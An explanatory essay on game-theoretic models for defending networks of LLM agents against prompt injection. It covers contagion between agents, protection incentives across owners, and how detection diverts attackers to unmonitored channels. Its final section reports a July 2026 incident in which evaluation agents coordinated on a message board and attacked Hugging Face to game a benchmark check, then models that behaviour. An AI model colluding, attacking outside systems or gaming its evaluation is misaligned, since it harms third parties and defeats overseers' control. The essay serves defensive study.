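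4. The attacker doesn't see the reset and still believes that both agents are malicious. A probe suggests that the reviewer is now benign, but the attacker has no need to inject again, because the web worker's next report compromises the reviewer a second time.

The defender mistakenly treated the two agents separately. The reviewer probably got the instruction from something it read, so an alarm on the reviewer should have made the defender suspect the web worker too. Isolating the web worker would have stopped the spread before it reached the planner, though the company would have lost its product research for a while.

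Tracking such links exactly soon becomes impractical, because three agents have eight possible combinations of modes and twenty have more than a million. Lanier and Vorobeychik therefore let CyGym's players act on a limited history of observations instead of exact probabilities. The defender in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* is more cautious. It gets no alerts before deciding where to put the next detectors, and plans as if a copy of the attacker were at every possible starting point.

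### How to solve a game that exists only in a simulator

Nobody can write down the payoffs of a game like the ANSG as a formula. To find out how a defender's policy does against an attacker's, someone has to run the simulator with both, many times. Lanier and colleagues solve the game with policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that builds up a pool of policies for each side:

1. Start with a few policies for the defender and a few for the attacker.
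2. Simulate every pairing to estimate a table of payoffs.
3. Solve the table for a Nash equilibrium, which will usually mix several policies on each side.
4. Train one new policy per side as a best response to the other side's mixture, and add both to the pool.
5. Repeat until neither new policy does better than the current mixture.

The scanning game from the first section shows why this works. Suppose the pool starts with "scan the mail worker" for the defender and "attack by email" for the attacker, who earns 0. The attacker's best response is to attack by web page, which earns 1. The defender then adds "scan the web worker". The table now has all four entries, and its solution is the same as before, in which the defender scans the web worker a quarter of the time. Neither side can improve on it with a new policy, so the search stops.

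A search of this kind reaches a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game if its best responses are exact, as Lanier and Vorobeychik note in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026). In a large network game, reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses. The search may therefore stop because no better attack exists or because training failed to find one.

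The measure of success is exploitability. Let $p$ and $q$ be the defender's and attacker's mixtures, and let the tables $D$ and $A$ hold their payoffs. Then

$$\varepsilon = \max\Big\{\max_i (Dq)_i - p^\top Dq,\;\; \max_j (Ap)_j - q^\top Ap\Big\}.$$

The exploitability is the larger of what the defender could gain by switching to the best single policy in the pool and what the attacker could gain by doing the same. It is zero at an equilibrium.

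### Simulating only the payoffs that matter

Most of the computing time is spent filling in the payoff table, which grows with the product of the two pools' sizes. Lanier and colleagues' main contribution is a way to avoid simulating much of the table.

Suppose the attacker's mixture never uses a certain policy. The defender's payoffs against that policy have no weight in the defender's part of the formula, so errors in them do no harm. The attacker's payoffs from that policy still matter when the defender plays a policy in its own mixture, because they show whether the attacker would gain by switching. If the pools hold $n_D$ and $n_A$ policies and the equilibrium uses $s_D$ and $s_A$ of them, the number of pairings that need simulating is

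$$B^* = n_D s_A + n_A s_D - s_D s_A.$$

If each side has seven policies and uses two of them, this takes 24 of the 49 pairings. The saving depends on the game. In two of the paper's test games, with 21 policies on each side, the equilibrium used two policies per side and needed only 18% of the table. In Colonel Blotto, a test game where players divide soldiers among several fields, the equilibrium used twelve policies per side and needed 82%.

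Since the equilibrium isn't known in advance, Lanier and colleagues' method has to guess which pairings will matter. It predicts the missing payoffs from those already simulated, solves many slightly different versions of the table, and gives each unsimulated pairing the score

$$\tilde p_i\,\tilde q_j\,\hat\sigma_{ij}.$$

The first two terms are roughly how often the solutions use each policy, and the third is the uncertainty in the predicted payoff. The method usually simulates the pairing with the highest score, but 15% of its choices are random because an attack policy can look just like a harmless one to the prediction model and still be far more damaging. Lanier and colleagues prove that any fixed rule based only on how policies look and on past results can miss such an attack.

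The ANSG test used a pool of seven policies per side. Every method started with 36 of the 49 payoffs already known, as if from earlier rounds, and could simulate up to 13 more. Over 16 runs, the new method reached the lowest exploitability with one extra payoff. A version that made the same kind of predictions but chose pairings at random needed four, and two simpler methods needed most of the 13. The predictions came from a basic model of how well each policy does overall, because a neural network had done worse than filling in the average.

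This is good evidence that the method reduces the simulation needed for a small table, but it gives little indication of how safe the resulting defence is. The scores are in raw payoff units and the paper doesn't give the range of payoffs, so it's unclear whether the random version's remaining exploitability of about 15,700 after three payoffs is large.

The results are easier to interpret on the artificial test games, where payoffs run from 0 to 1. After twelve rounds on the easier game, the method's exploitability averaged 0.024, compared with 0.091 for the best competing method on the same budget. Simulating every payoff took three times as many runs and gave 0.036, but the difference from 0.024 could be due to chance. On Colonel Blotto, full simulation did better, with 0.045 against the method's 0.082.

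### What a low exploitability score means

Like any equilibrium guarantee, the score applies only to the strategies included in the game. The ANSG test included seven policies per side, and a real attacker could look for one outside that set. Training a new attacker against the finished defence is a stronger test, but its strength depends on how well that attacker is trained.

Lanier and colleagues also give an upper bound on exploitability that an analyst can calculate without simulating the whole table. The bound is valid but very loose at the numbers of simulator runs they tested. On the easier games, with four runs per pairing, it was about 0.94 on a scale that ends at 1, while the true values averaged below 0.04. Lowering the bound to 0.05 would take more than 32,000 runs, about 18 times as many as simulating the full table at four runs per pairing. Even then, it would not account for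 attacks outside the pool or errors in the simulator.

A defence can also have low exploitability and still let many attacks through. The paper doesn't report how often the ANSG's equilibrium defender audits, reprompts, resets or isolates agents, so the closest evidence is Lanier and Vorobeychik's earlier study of CyGym. They simulated Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against US infrastructure, on a network where 40% of the devices start compromised. The table shows how three defences perform against the attacker's equilibrium strategy. In the last two columns, the attacker also has one exploit that the defender doesn't know about.

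| Defence | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff, secret exploit | Attacker's payoff, secret exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | −14.7 | 1,328 | −32.4 | 612 |
| None | −38.4 | 1,274 | −108.4 | 954 |
| Scan every 7 days, reset every 30 | −442.2 | 840 | −1,500.1 | 780 |

When both sides know all the exploits, the equilibrium defence gives the defender the best payoff, but the attacker does slightly better than with no defence. The fixed schedule hurts the attacker most but leaves the defender with a very low payoff, probably because scans and resets interrupt so much work. With a secret exploit, the equilibrium defence gives the defender the highest payoff of the three and the attacker the lowest. The researchers tested only one fixed schedule of their own choosing, so its failure doesn't show that every static defence would do badly.

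Lanier and Vorobeychik also found that the equilibrium defender scans less as work becomes more valuable, defence becomes more expensive and the network grows. When defence is expensive enough, the defender stops defending altogether. This can be the right choice given the payoffs, with an exploitability of zero, but few people would call the network secure. Anyone using such a result should therefore look at how many agents end up compromised as well as at exploitability.

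In a general-sum game, even exact equilibrium play doesn't protect the defender from an attacker with unexpected motives. In the scanning game where the company loses 10 from a leak through the mail worker, the equilibrium has an exploitability of zero and an average loss of about 0.91. At the equilibrium scanning odds, the attacker earns 0.75 from either route, so switching entirely to email would gain the attacker nothing but would raise the company's average loss to 2.5. Exploitability doesn't capture this added loss because it measures what the attacker could gain by switching, not what the defender would lose.

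Tests on live models remove some of the doubt about the simulator. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also model prompt injection as a partially observable general-sum game, but they train a real LLM agent against an attacker that learns too. Each side practises against both the latest and earlier versions of the other, much as PSRO builds up its pools. The agent then learns from examples in which stronger models completed their tasks safely under attack. Attack success fell from 41% to 0.2%, and the share of tasks completed safely rose from 40% to 76%. This is much closer to a real deployment than the ANSG, but it covers one agent rather than a network. The attacker in the test could rewrite its text during a task, but its training had ended, so estimating the finished agent's exploitability would require training a new attacker specifically to beat it.

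## When agents have different owners: who pays for protection

In the games so far, one defender protects the whole network, but many networks of LLM agents have no such defender. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues distinguish teams of agents designed for one task from decentralised systems, whose agents may have competing objectives. When a supplier's sales agent deals with a customer's purchasing agent, each company pays to protect its own agent, but an attack that compromises either agent can hurt both companies. How much each company should spend therefore depends on how much the other spends.

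### Two owners

In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) ask whether firms have enough reason to protect themselves against a risk that depends on what other firms do. Their main example is airlines that decide whether to screen bags, some of which will transfer to another airline's plane. The same game fits two companies, A and B, whose agents exchange messages.

An attacker compromises an unprotected agent directly with probability 0.2, and the agent's owner then loses 100. Protection costs 19 and stops every direct attack, but not an attack that arrives in a message from the other company's agent. An unprotected agent passes on a compromise with probability 0.1. The table gives the expected cost to A, then to B.

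| | B protects | B does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| A protects | 19, 19 | 29, 20 |
| A does not protect | 20, 29 | 28, 28 |

If B protects, A can pay 19 for protection or expect to lose 20 without it, so A protects. If B does not protect, A's expected cost is 29 with protection and 28 without it, so A does not protect either. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one where both companies protect and one where neither does. Each company's expected cost is 9 higher when neither protects.

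B's choice affects A's because A can lose the 100 only once. Protection saves A from an expected direct loss of 20, but if B is unprotected, B's agent would have caused the loss anyway a tenth of the time, so A saves only 18. Kunreuther and Heal justify the assumption of a single loss by noting that a second bomb on a plane adds no damage to the first. The assumption also suits a customer database whose secrets an attacker can steal only once. If every compromise did fresh damage, such as another fraudulent payment, protection would save A 20 whatever B did, and A would always buy it at 19.

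The outcome also depends on the price.

| Price of protection | What each company does | Cheapest for the two together |
|---|---|---|
| Below 18 | Always protects | Both protect |
| 18 to 20 | Protects only if the other does | Both protect |
| 20 to 28 | Never protects | Both protect |
| Above 28 | Never protects | Neither protects |

When protection costs between 18 and 20, a credible promise by one company to get it is enough to persuade the other to do the same. Between 20 and 28, a promise won't persuade the other company, because each does better without protection even when the other has it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and only outside pressure or a binding agreement can solve it.

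More neighbours make things worse. If an agent has $k$ unprotected neighbours, each of which can pass on a compromise independently, its owner saves

$$pL(1-q)^k$$

by protecting it, where $p$ is the probability of a direct attack succeeding, $q$ the probability that a neighbour passes one on, and $L$ the loss. With the numbers above, the saving falls from 18 with one unprotected neighbour to about 12 with five, 7 with ten and 2.4 with twenty.

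Kunreuther and Heal find this steep fall in their model of computer networks but not in their airline model. For airlines, the saving with ten unprotected neighbours would still be about 18. A dangerous bag can go to only one plane, whereas a virus can copy itself to every machine. Planted instructions can also copy themselves, so agents are closer to the computer case.

The same formula shows how many owners must protect themselves before the rest will follow. With ten owners and a price of 15, each will protect if at most two of the others are unprotected, so seven must commit before the remaining three follow. In *Interdependent Security: A General Model*, Heal and Kunreuther characterise the smallest group that can tip everyone else into protecting, and show that it is also the cheapest group to win over.

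### When protection also works against neighbours

Some protection works more like a vaccine and blocks an attack wherever it comes from. Aspnes, Chang and Yampolskiy (2005) study this case in what later work calls the inoculation game. Each of the $n$ owners in a network either pays $C$ to protect their machine or risks losing $L$ if it is infected. A virus starts at a random machine and spreads to every machine it can reach without passing through a protected one. An unprotected owner in a connected group of $k$ unprotected machines therefore loses $kL/n$ on average.

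Ten agents in a star, with a loss of 100 and a protection price of 95, have two sorts of equilibrium, each with one protected agent. If the hub's owner buys protection, each outer agent is cut off from the rest and its owner expects to lose 10, so the total cost is 185. If the owner of an outer agent buys it instead, the other nine agents remain connected and their owners each expect to lose 90, so none of them will pay 95 for protection. The owner who has protection keeps it because giving it up would mean a certain loss of 100. The total cost in this case is 905.

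We can measure this waste with the ratio that Bindel and colleagues used for opinions, which divides the cost at equilibrium by the lowest possible cost. For the worst equilibrium, this ratio is called the price of anarchy. Here it is $905/185$, or about 4.9, and in a star of 100 agents where protection is priced at 99.5, it is about 50. Aspnes and colleagues prove that in the worst case the price of anarchy grows in proportion to the number of machines.

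The price of anarchy has a smaller upper bound in networks without large hubs. *Inoculation strategies for bounded degree graphs* (2023) proves that it is at most of order $\sqrt{n\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the largest number of connections any machine has. Ignoring a constant factor, this gives 20 for 100 agents with at most four connections each, compared with about 100 for the star. Limiting connections can keep an infection below its threshold, and it also limits the harm from owners who look after only themselves.

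In Goyal and Vigier (2014), *Attack, defence, and contagion in networks*, the adversary sees the network and its defences, then chooses where to attack first and where to go after each success. Each fight over a machine is a Tullock contest, in which a side's chance of winning rises with its share of the resources committed there. Goyal and Vigier prove that in a wide variety of circumstances the best design is a star with every defensive resource at the hub. They also give conditions under which several hubs, or separate networks, are better.

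Their theorem assumes one designer who pays for everything, so it shows what the owners should want without predicting what they will do. If the price of protection in the ten-agent star rises to 150, the hub's owner will not buy it, because it saves that owner at most 100. The ten owners together then lose 1,000, instead of 240 with the hub protected. The nine outer owners could cover the missing 50 by paying the hub's owner less than 6 each, and each would save 90. But each would rather leave the payment to the other eight.

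### Contagion and too little protection

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers, apply this reasoning to AI agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They consider institutions whose agents can compromise one another along a directed graph with contact matrix $A$, where each link passes on a fraction $t$ of the risk at its source. The matrix $G = (I - tA)^{-1}$ adds up the risk that travels along every path, so $G_{ij}$ measures how strongly trouble at institution $i$ affects institution $j$.

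Each institution chooses a level of prevention between 0 and 1, at a cost that rises with the square of the level. Within those limits, the level it chooses for itself and the level that would be best for everyone are

$$c_i^{\text{own}} = b\,G_{ii}, \qquad c_i^{\text{best}} = b\sum_j G_{ij},$$

where $b$ combines the rate of attacks, the size of the loss and the cost of prevention. An institution takes account of trouble that starts with it and comes back to it, but not of trouble that it sends to others.

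Suppose five customers' agents read from a supplier's agent, which reads nothing from them. If $t = 0.2$, then $G_{ii} = 1$ and the sum is $1 + 5 \times 0.2 = 2$, so the supplier buys half the prevention that would be best for the group. The customers' agents pass nothing on, so their owners buy the amount that is best for the group.

In Nagaraj and Lee's model, each institution's best choice stays the same whatever its neighbours do, so there is no better equilibrium to move to. They stress that the problem is therefore not a coordination failure. Their model differs from Kunreuther and Heal's because risks from different sources add up, whereas the airline can lose its plane only once. Whether owners could solve the problem by meeting therefore depends partly on whether a second compromise does as much damage as the first, which will vary from one job to another.

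The theorem also assumes that the rate of attacks stays the same no matter how well each institution protects itself. The result is proven under these assumptions, but the parameter values are illustrative, and nobody has estimated $t$ for a real group of institutions.

### Attackers who choose, and too much protection

Nagaraj and Lee drop the fixed rate in other theorems, including one about a foundation model that many agents share. An attack on the model reaches all of them, so its value to the attacker grows with the number of agents, while its cost is assumed not to grow. If attacking the model costs 50 more than attacking one agent, and each compromised agent is worth 2, the model becomes the better target once more than 26 agents use it. An owner who picks the popular model slightly raises everyone's risk and has no reason to take that into account.

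Nagaraj and Lee's deflection theorem is about channels of attack, not owners. In their model, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a channel the defender can monitor and one the defender cannot. They assume the irreversible harm occurs through the second channel. More monitoring makes the first channel less rewarding, so the attacker shifts effort to the second and the harm there rises.

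Detection can reduce total harm even when it pushes attacks onto an unmonitored channel. If two channels start out equally rewarding and harm grows as the square root of effort, one unit of spending on detection moves the share of effort on the unmonitored channel from 50% to 88%. Harm through that channel rises by a third, but total harm falls by a quarter. By the theorem's formula, detection does more harm than good in this example only if harm through the unmonitored channel is more than about 2.5 times as serious as harm through the monitored one. The result also depends on the attacker having a fixed budget of effort. An attacker who could buy any amount of effort at a constant price would put the same amount into the unmonitored channel whether or not the defender watched the other.

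Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, argues that attacks also move between owners, which reverses the usual conclusion that defenders spend too little. The attacker picks the defender with the highest expected value, meaning the chance of a breach times what a breach is worth. Each defender's spending pushes the attacker toward someone else, so defenders spend too much on avoiding being picked.

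Bono proves results about a single defender, and presents the claim about many defenders as an economic argument that no equilibrium model yet supports. A small game with invented numbers shows when that claim would hold. An attacker strikes the less protected of two companies, or tosses a coin if they are equally protected. An attack on an unprotected company always succeeds, and the company loses 100. Protection again costs 19 but now stops only a fifth of attacks, and there is no contagion.

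With no protection, each company expects to lose 50. A company that protects alone pays 19 and sends the attacker to its neighbour, which loses 100. If both protect, each pays 19 and expects to lose another 40, for a total of 59. Each company does better by protecting, whatever the other does, so both protect. Together they spend 38 to reduce their combined expected loss by 20, which leaves both worse off than if neither had protected.

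If protection had stopped every attack, both companies would have paid 19 and avoided an expected loss of 50. Targeting alone therefore doesn't make owners overspend on protection. They overspend when protection mostly shifts attacks from one owner to another and costs more than the losses it prevents across the whole group.

In *Network Security and Contagion*, Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar likewise say that the usual argument for why owners underinvest in security is incomplete. One owner's protection benefits others, but security investments are also strategic substitutes, meaning that an owner has less reason to invest when others invest more.

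### Which assumption decides

Under blind contagion, where attacks spread without chosen targets, protecting one agent also benefits its neighbours by removing a source of attacks, so owners buy too little protection. When an attacker picks targets, protecting one agent can divert the attack to a neighbour, and owners may buy too much. A planted instruction on a public web page that any agent might read is closer to blind contagion, while an attacker trying to compromise one of several banks' payment agents is closer to the targeted case.

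Networks of agents can have both diversion and contagion, because an attack diverted to another company's agent may come back through a message. Suppose that in the two-company game a compromised agent infects the other company's agent with probability $r$, and that protection doesn't stop this infection. A company that protects alone now expects to lose $19 + 100r$, compared with $50 + 50r$ if neither protects. Protecting alone therefore lowers its expected loss only if $r$ is below 0.62. Above that, neither company gains by protecting first, and the worry is again that neither will protect.

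An owner's incentive to buy protection also depends on whether attackers can see it. Kunreuther and Heal compare a burglar alarm advertised by a sign outside, which sends the thief to another house, and an alarm the thief cannot detect. Hidden alarms make every house riskier to rob. They cite Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt's study of LoJack, a hidden device for tracing stolen cars. In high-crime areas, each additional LoJack brought society benefits worth up to 15 times its cost, but the people who installed the devices received less than a tenth of the benefit. So owners can buy too little protection if it is invisible, even against thieves who choose their targets. An agent's defences may not stay invisible for long if attackers can probe it.

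### Liability and insurance

If A had to pay for the damage its agent passed on to B, A would count that damage as its own. In the original two-company game, A would then pay up to 30 for protection when B is protected, instead of up to 20. If protection costs 25, for example, this would solve the prisoner's dilemma.

The difficulty is proving where an attack came from. Kunreuther and Heal cite the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103, where investigators needed months of forensic work to establish which bag had carried the bomb and where the bag had come from. At a price of 25, A would buy protection only if B could prove the source of an attack more than half the time. That may be hard with LLM agents. The wording of the plain-text OpenClaw worm changed from copy to copy, so a victim might not find matching text in the agent that sent it.

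Liability does little to reduce overspending on protection. A company whose defences divert an attacker to its neighbour has not passed on a compromise, and a court is unlikely to punish it for having good security.

Insurance has a similar gap. If B is unprotected, A's insurer saves only 18 when A buys protection, so it won't offer a discount large enough to cover its price of 19. A single insurer covering both companies could require both to buy protection and give each a discount of 20. Insurance can also make owners careless if the insurer cannot check what they do.

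### Minimum standards and subsidies

Requiring everyone to protect solves both the coordination problem and the dilemma, provided someone can check compliance. At a price of 19, a fine of just over 1 is enough to make protection A's best choice even if B is unprotected, and nobody pays it once both protect. With ten unprotected neighbours, the fine would have to exceed 12. A subsidy of the same size has the same effect, but the government has to pay it.

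A uniform standard can still misdirect spending. In the inoculation game, making all ten owners in the star pay 95 each would cost 950, more than the total cost in the bad equilibrium, while protecting only the hub would reduce the total to 185. Finding the best set of machines to protect is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large network. Aspnes and colleagues give an approximation method that finds a set whose total cost is within a factor of order $\log^2 n$ of the lowest possible. Nagaraj and Lee would set each institution's minimum according to how strongly it can affect others. In the supplier example, this doubles the supplier's prevention and leaves the customers' unchanged.

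Subsidies for only some owners can lose part of their effect because the other owners cut their own effort. *BRAID* (Nowrouzi, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to predict the equilibria of security games in which neighbours' efforts add to an owner's own. In the simplest of these games, an owner's best effort is a target minus a weighted sum of its neighbours' efforts, and the target is higher when effort is cheaper. Say two owners each have a target of 10 and count half of the other's effort towards it. Both settle at an effort of about 6.7. If a subsidy raises one owner's target to 12, that owner's effort rises by about 2.7 and the other's falls by about 1.3. The unsubsidised owner spends less and is exactly as safe as before.

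Requiring only some companies to buy protection can backfire when an attacker chooses its targets. Suppose two companies can each buy visible protection that always works and costs 60, and an attacker will strike one of them, causing a loss of 100. Neither buys it, since each expects to lose only 50. If a regulator makes one company buy it, the attacker would strike the other, so that company buys it too. Together they pay 120 to prevent a loss of 100. Kunreuther and Heal note the same chain reaction when an insurer makes some homeowners install alarms.

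Owners could also enforce a standard themselves. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could have its members refuse bags transferred from airlines that do not screen. Companies could similarly have their agents reject messages from agents without an agreed level of protection. That would cut off contagion from outsiders and give them a reason to join, but members would lose the business they turn away. Members would also need a reliable way to tell protected agents from those that only claim to be protected.

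### Shared signals

Bono would move money from private defence to shared warnings about attacks. The formal argument concerns one organisation with $N$ places where an attacker can strike, which all draw on the same limited capacity to process warning signs. It compares how much a little more attacker investment raises the chance of a breach with how much a little more defence lowers it. Before either side has invested, this ratio is

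$$R_0 = \frac{R_1 N}{1+\gamma(N-1)},$$

where $R_1$ is the ratio for a single place and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is how far a warning in one place helps detection in another. A ratio below 1 favours the defender.

With $R_1 = 0.5$ and ten places to defend, the ratio is 5 if warnings help only where they arise and 0.5 if they help everywhere. The ratio drops below 1 once $\gamma$ passes about 0.44, so even partial sharing can change which side has the advantage.

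Extending the argument from one organisation to many again relies on analogy. Some campaigns can be detected only when several companies compare what they have seen, and Bono expects each company to contribute too little because most of the benefit goes to the others. If a report costs its sender 3 and saves each of ten companies 1, no company sends it voluntarily, although the group would gain 7. A shared warning, unlike a visible alarm, does not protect one company by diverting the attacker to another. Sharing warnings is therefore attractive under both assumptions about the attacker, but someone has to pay for the reports or require them.

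Pooling helps less if every company's monitor runs on the same model. Nagaraj and Lee show that when monitors' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten monitors reduces the variance of the error to 37% of one monitor's, and averaging a thousand still leaves 30%. Warnings may also come too late. Bono points out that when a compromised supplier automatically passes an attack to its customers, shared signals cannot stop that step and can only help catch what the attacker does next. A customer whose agent trusts the supplier's messages would still depend on how much the supplier had chosen to spend on protection.

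## When the agents themselves choose whether to attack

Most of the models so far start with an outsider who compromises the first agent. An attack can also begin among uncompromised agents if enough of them conclude that attacking would help with their own tasks. The agents are then the players, and the question is what makes each of them join.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. Most ran on a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's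 *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But the agents had read the benchmark's paper, which describes a second check on how an agent obtained its flag, and they expected to fail that check. OpenAI's own scorer did not include it, so submitting the flag would have been enough to pass.

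The attack was mainly a search for information about this imagined check. Of the 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 sought a solution or other agents' records of their work. These counts come from an AI classifier whose labels the investigators had no time to review in detail.

The published record of individual agents lists 1,206 that read the board and 684 that attacked. For 32 hours on 9 and 10 July, about 22% of the agents on the board were taking part. On 11 July the share rose to about 92% in roughly half a day. It stayed there until early the next morning, when hundreds of runs ended at nearly the same time, probably because an outside process killed them.

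### A game with a thousand small players

*Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) tries to explain this pattern. A mean field game has so many similar players that no single player can noticeably change the aggregate, such as the number of agents attacking each hour. Each player responds to that aggregate rather than to particular opponents.

To solve such a game, one guesses how the aggregate will change over time, works out every player's best response to that guess, and uses the sum of the responses as the next guess. The players are in equilibrium when the sum matches the guess. Kolokoltsov and Bensoussan had earlier used a game of this kind to study computer owners deciding whether to defend their machines, whereas the players in Graber's game are the attackers.

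The player is an agent that has read the board. It has the right flag but got it the wrong way, and it expects its record to show this. A pass is worth 1 and a fail is worth 0. If the agent thinks there is a probability $\pi$ that someone will check how it got the flag, its expected payoff from doing nothing is $1-\pi$.

This suggests why agents with impossible tasks filled the board. Such an agent would score 0 alone, so reading the board could only help. An agent that could solve its task honestly would score 1 alone, and reading the board would lower that to $1-\pi$.

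Attacking changes the agent's prospects through three rates:

- The hazard $\eta$ is the rate at which the agent expects someone to catch it and shut it down, which would mean a score of 0.
- Its own effect $\psi$ is the rate at which an attacker finds a way to make its own record look legitimate.
- The collective effect $C$ is the credit that the agent gives itself for helping the others. It multiplies how much the agent cares about their scores, how much one more attacker speeds up the search for a fix that works for everyone, and how many agents are on the board.

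If there will be a check, the agent is heading for a fail and has nothing to lose, so an attack can only help. If there won't be one, the agent is heading for a pass, and all an attack can do is get it shut down. When nobody else is attacking, the gain per unit of time is therefore

$$\pi(\psi + C) - (1-\pi)\eta,$$

which is zero at the threshold belief

$$\pi^{**} = \frac{\eta}{\eta + \psi + C}.$$

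With a hazard of 1, an own effect of 2 and a collective effect of 7, the threshold is $1/(1+2+7) = 0.1$, so an agent that sees a 10% chance of a check is indifferent between attacking and not attacking. At a belief of 0.2, the expected gain from attacking is $0.2 \times 9 = 1.8$ and the expected loss is $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$, so the agent attacks. Without the collective effect, the threshold rises to $1/(1+2)$, or one third.

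Graber proves that if every agent's belief is at or below the threshold, calculated with $C$ at the board's largest size, no agent attacks, whatever the others do. Above the threshold, at least one agent will attack, provided it runs while the board is full enough. The threshold does not determine how many others attack. With these numbers, every agent attacks at some point if the shared belief is above one third, and possibly only some do if it is between 0.1 and one third.

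Unselfish agents are more dangerous in this model because they take the collective effect into account, whereas an agent that cares only about its own score needs a belief above one third before it attacks. Wijk and colleagues found many agents that cared about the other agents, or at least acted as if they did. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others.

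Shrinking the board helps only up to a point. With half as many agents at the peak, the collective effect is 3.5 and the threshold is about 0.15. If an agent's own effect were still 2, it would attack even when alone at any belief above one third. In practice, an isolated agent's effect would probably be much smaller, because it would have to discover for itself what it could otherwise have read in other agents' posts.

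### Joining together without copying

Wijk and colleagues count 533 agents as active on the board during the surge, and more than 90% of them joined the attack. This looks like imitation, or like a bank run, in which each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors more reason to withdraw. Economists call such choices strategic complements, but in Graber's base model attacks are generally strategic substitutes, like the security investments in the previous section.

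A fix found by one agent works for all, so an agent can do better by waiting when others attack. Suppose an agent thinks a check is 50% likely. An attack has a 40% chance of fixing its own record and a 20% chance of getting it shut down, and otherwise changes nothing. If nobody else attacks, attacking is worth $0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.6$ and waiting is worth 0.5. If other attackers have a 50% chance of finding a fix for everyone, attacking is worth $0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.7$ and waiting is worth 0.75, so the agent does better to wait.

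Agents can still join all at once if they all receive the same news. During the incident, agents posted six discoveries that made attacking more useful, four of them on 11 July. In the model, each discovery raises the own effect, which lowers the threshold. With a hazard of 1 and no collective effect, raising the own effect from 2 to 4 lowers the threshold from one third to one fifth. Agents with beliefs between those two values would then start attacking, even if none knew what the others were doing.

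In Graber's later model, agents do not respond to one another's attacks, because there is no collective effect and no shared fix. They differ only in how strongly they believe in the check and in when they arrive and leave. In the best-fitting version, each discovery doubles the own effect, and all six together lower the threshold from 0.91 to about 0.14. Agents above 0.91 attack from the start, which produces the long period with a steady minority of attackers. Agents below 0.14 never attack, and the rest start attacking in batches as the discoveries occur.

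The board still matters in this account because it carries the news. The agents here do not compromise their neighbours, as they would in an infection model.

### How the models did against the record

Graber tested each version on six features of the record, using tolerances set before the refinements. The later model is the version in which agents do not respond to each other.

| | Record | Base model | Later model |
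|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agents on the board that ever attacked | 57% | 54% | 58% |
| Share attacking in the 32 hours before the surge | 22%, steady | No steady level | 21%, steady |
| When half of those present were attacking (11 July, UTC) | 09:30 | 09:30 | 11:30 |
| Share attacking at the end of the surge | 92% | 71% | 83% |
| Most new attackers in one hour | 100 | 309 | 117 |
| Attackers' median time left on arrival, as a multiple of non-attackers' | 3.9 | 1.3 | 2.9 |

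The base model failed, with a typical error of 0.054 in the cumulative share of attackers. An S-shaped curve with three adjustable parameters and no theory behind it did better, at 0.043. The model's agents all hold the same belief and see the same situation, so they tend to join at the same time, and the model cannot produce a minority that attacks for a day and a half while the majority holds back.

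The later model cut the error to about 0.021 and met five of the six targets. It narrowly missed the sixth, which required at least 85% of agents to be attacking at the end. This is an improvement, but the model was given the times of the six discoveries, which largely fix when the surge happens. The spread of beliefs was also set to whatever fitted best, because nobody has measured what the agents believed. Only 88 of the 3,001 usable settings in that search beat the S-shaped curve.

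Graber concedes that the incident in the last row of the table cannot test claims about how remaining time affects the choice to attack. A fifth of all the runs ended within the same fifteen minutes, and among agents present at the same moment, attackers and non-attackers had almost the same time left. Graber did not fit anything to this row, which would otherwise make it stronger evidence.

Some of the remaining error comes from assuming that agents never stop attacking once they start. In the record, 28 of the 684 attackers stopped while their runs continued. Late on 11 July, 48 of the 565 agents on the board were not attacking, and 39 of those had never attacked. Graber's next step would be a model in which agents can stop attacking and some never join.

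### The few agents behind the discoveries

Graber also tried to generate the discoveries within the model by having them arrive faster when more agents attacked. This adds a strategic complementarity to the game, because more attackers bring earlier discoveries, which raise the return from attacking.

It also makes the order of events matter. With a hazard of 1, an own effect of 2 and a collective effect of 7, no attack starts at a belief of 0.08. If a discovery raised the own effect to 12, the threshold would fall to 0.05, so an attack already under way might continue at a belief too low to have started one. In one simulation with an invented population, the same settings led to no attack when the calculation began with no agents attacking, but to 70% of agents attacking when it began with all of them attacking. A defender who tries to lower the agents' beliefs only after the first attacks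 may therefore have to lower them much further.

The idea did not explain what happened in July. With the population in the record, the versions of this kind that matched the late surge stopped matching it once Graber calculated them with finer time steps. In a version with gradual discoveries, the attackers' knowledge reached its halfway point a median of 20 hours after the surge it was supposed to cause. Agents do not search until one of them attacks, and those that expect a discovery prefer to wait for others to make it.

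A handful of agents made the discoveries. Graber distinguishes a dozen or so that produced and directed the breakthroughs, about a hundred that reproduced and packaged them, and roughly 700 that used the results. Wijk and colleagues estimate that a single agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to that agent. A mean field game averages such agents into the crowd, so it can describe how the crowd responded but can't explain why the discoveries came when they did. Graber suggests adding a few major players to the game, but as far as he knows, nobody has built a version in which those players produce lasting public breakthroughs.

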